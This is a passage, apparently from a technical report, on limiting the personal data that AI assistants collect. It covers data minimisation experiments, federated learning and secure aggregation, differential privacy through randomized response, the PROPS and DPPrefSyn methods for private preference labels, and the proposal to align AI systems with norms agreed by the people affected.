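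| All | 0% | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.793 |

The first method kept 99% of its quality with 15 ratings of widely rated films. The second ranked films equally well with one rating or all of them, which suggests that its ranking hardly depended on the individual's history. Its predictions of exact ratings did get worse with fewer ratings. Some individuals lost much more quality than the average, and the characteristics that Biega and colleagues examined, such as the number of ratings and the variety of genres, did little to explain which individuals these were.

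*What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) sets a target for the quality of each person's recommendations and tests several ways of reducing their history to meet it, using three datasets of films and songs. The most successful method under strict targets starts with the full history and repeatedly removes the item that matters least, until removing another would push quality below the target. To keep 98% of each person's estimated quality, a simple recommender needed 16% to 49% of the history, depending on the dataset, and a more accurate one needed 49% to 67%. To keep all of the quality, the more accurate one needed at least 98% of the history. The legal principle that companies may use only necessary data would therefore hardly limit a company that could call data necessary whenever it helps slightly.

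These experiments reduce intrusion by less than the percentages suggest. Leysen and colleagues' software needs the whole history to decide what to drop, so it limits what a company keeps and uses but not what the company collects. Both studies also used other people's full histories to train the recommender. A company could collect less by testing with volunteers how much data it needs, then asking everyone else for only that much, such as ratings of 15 well-known films.

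### Keeping data on the device

If an assistant runs entirely on the student's laptop, it can learn from her drafts without sending them to the company. The remaining risk is that someone else could open her laptop, as with the screen recordings that stayed on participants' computers. But the company then learns nothing that would improve the assistant for others.

Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, lets a company train a model without collecting people's raw data. The company sends its current model to many devices. Each device trains the model a little on its own data and sends back only the changes, which the company averages into a new model. In 2018 Google researchers reported that a next-word prediction model trained this way for the company's phone keyboard predicted somewhat better than one trained on its servers. So for some tasks, keeping the raw data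 on people's devices doesn't reduce fidelity.

The changes can still reveal the data used to compute them. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed images and text from such changes. Secure aggregation makes this harder by letting the company learn only their total. Suppose one phone's change is 5 and another's is 8. The phones agree on a random number, say 17, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The company receives 22 and −9, which add up to the correct total of 13 without revealing either phone's change.

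However, local processing doesn't reduce what a sensor records. A webcam that scores the student's frowns still does so when the scores stay on her laptop, and it still films a friend who walks past. She also has to trust the company's software to do what the company promises.

### Differential privacy

Even a total can reveal something about one person, as can a finished model, which is what membership inference exploits. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A procedure $M$ is differentially private at level ε if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of results $S$,

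$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller ε means more privacy. Changing one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1. Many methods use a looser definition that adds a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side.

The simplest example is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Suppose the student prefers the more flattering of two drafts and would rather not admit it. Before sending her choice, her laptop flips it with probability

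$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 1, the laptop has about a 27% chance of flipping her vote. If the company receives a vote for flattery, she can plausibly say that the laptop flipped it. A company that started with even odds would be 73% sure that she prefers flattery.

The company can still learn what users prefer overall. If a share $p$ of them prefer flattery, the share of votes it receives for flattery will be about

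$$q = \gamma + (1-2\gamma)\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\gamma}{1-2\gamma}$$

For example, if 70% prefer flattery, about 59% of votes will favour it, and the formula turns 59% back into 70%. But dividing by 1 − 2γ, which is 0.46, magnifies random error by a factor of 2.16. The company needs 2.16² ≈ 4.7 times as many labels for the same precision when opinion is evenly split, and about 5.4 times as many when it is split 70 to 30.

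| ε | Labels flipped | Labels needed, if opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401 times as many |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 times |

The protection weakens as a person gives more labels. If the student rates 20 pairs of drafts at ε = 1 each, the guarantee for all her ratings together can be as weak as ε = 20, because someone who sees many noisy votes for flattery can average out the noise. So the company should collect the extra labels from new people.

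#### Getting more from noisy labels

*PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the error from flipped labels by training in stages. It first trains a language model on half of the flipped labels, then uses that model to predict the label for each comparison in the other half. PROPS combines the prediction with the flipped label according to how often each is wrong, which, with only two sources, always means using the more reliable one. At ε = 1, if the model is wrong less than 27% of the time, its predictions replace people's labels throughout the second half.

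With GPT-4 as judge, PROPS models won or tied 46% to 86% of comparisons with models trained on flipped labels alone. They won or tied 51% to 81% against models trained with DP-SGD, which adds noise to each training step instead. Because ties count in favour of PROPS, the figures near 50% don't show an improvement. In the best cases, PROPS won 2.5 times as often as flipped labels alone and three times as often as DP-SGD. The largest model had only about a billion parameters.

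PROPS hides only the labels, so the company still sees the questions and answers. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* introduces DPPrefSyn, which protects the whole comparison. DPPrefSyn groups similar comparisons, fits a simple reward model to each group with added noise, and uses these models to choose between new AI-written answers to public prompts. The chatbot trains only on the resulting artificial comparisons. At ε = 2, its answers beat the human-preferred answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset 56.5% of the time, compared with 37.0% for a chatbot trained on the real data with DP-SGD.

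Training on the real data without privacy protection reached only 38.7%, so much of DPPrefSyn's gain probably comes from the quality of the AI-written answers. The paper reports that DPPrefSyn still did better when both approaches used the same prompts or the same answer generator. In another test, though, DPPrefSyn with a weaker generator did worse than DP-SGD for two of the three chatbots.

#### Who the protection is against

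DPPrefSyn needs the original comparisons, so the company still has to collect them. The published version of PROPS also starts from the true labels and flips them itself. A company can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy while holding a complete record of everyone's answers. However, the later steps of PROPS would work equally well if people's own devices flipped the labels.

| Method | What the company sees | What someone probing the finished model can learn |
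|---|---|---|
| Assistant that learns only on the device | Nothing | There is no shared model |
| Federated learning | Each person's changes to the model | Possibly whether a record was used |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Only the total of the changes | Possibly whether a record was used |
| Randomized response on the device | Flipped labels, plus any text sent with them | Little about any one label |
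| PROPS or DPPrefSyn on the company's servers | Everything | Little about any one label (PROPS) or comparison (DPPrefSyn) |

Only methods that act before the data leaves the device limit what the company collects. Differential privacy on the company's servers is still worth having, because outsiders can attack a published model for years. But it doesn't help if the student objects to the company knowing what she wrote.

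### Following shared norms

All of these methods still try to find out what each person, or the average person, prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate and agree on. For example, students and professors might agree that a writing tutor should point out weak arguments and refuse to write whole essays. The tutor could then criticise a student's draft without first measuring how she reacts to criticism.

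An AI can learn shared standards with much less intrusion, because people can agree on them by discussing and voting on written proposals. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting rules did about as well on tests of language and maths as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and showed less social bias.

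The main objection is that a shared standard can't fit everyone. In Bose and colleagues' study, answers based on average preferences achieved 72% to 82% of the benefit of knowing a user's full profile. This is only a rough guide to how much a shared standard would lose, because an average preference is not an agreed norm, the users were simulated, and the preferences mostly concerned style. People with unusual needs would lose more. For example, a tutor that follows a sensible standard for essay feedback may overwhelm a student with dyslexia by correcting every spelling mistake.

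A standard doesn't have to rule out individual preferences. It can set the defaults and rely on what people choose to say for the rest, so a student could tell a tutor not to correct her spelling. This gets harder when an instruction conflicts with the purpose of the role, as when a student asks a tutor for nothing but praise. The people who agree on the standard would have to decide whether she can tell the tutor to stop criticizing her work.
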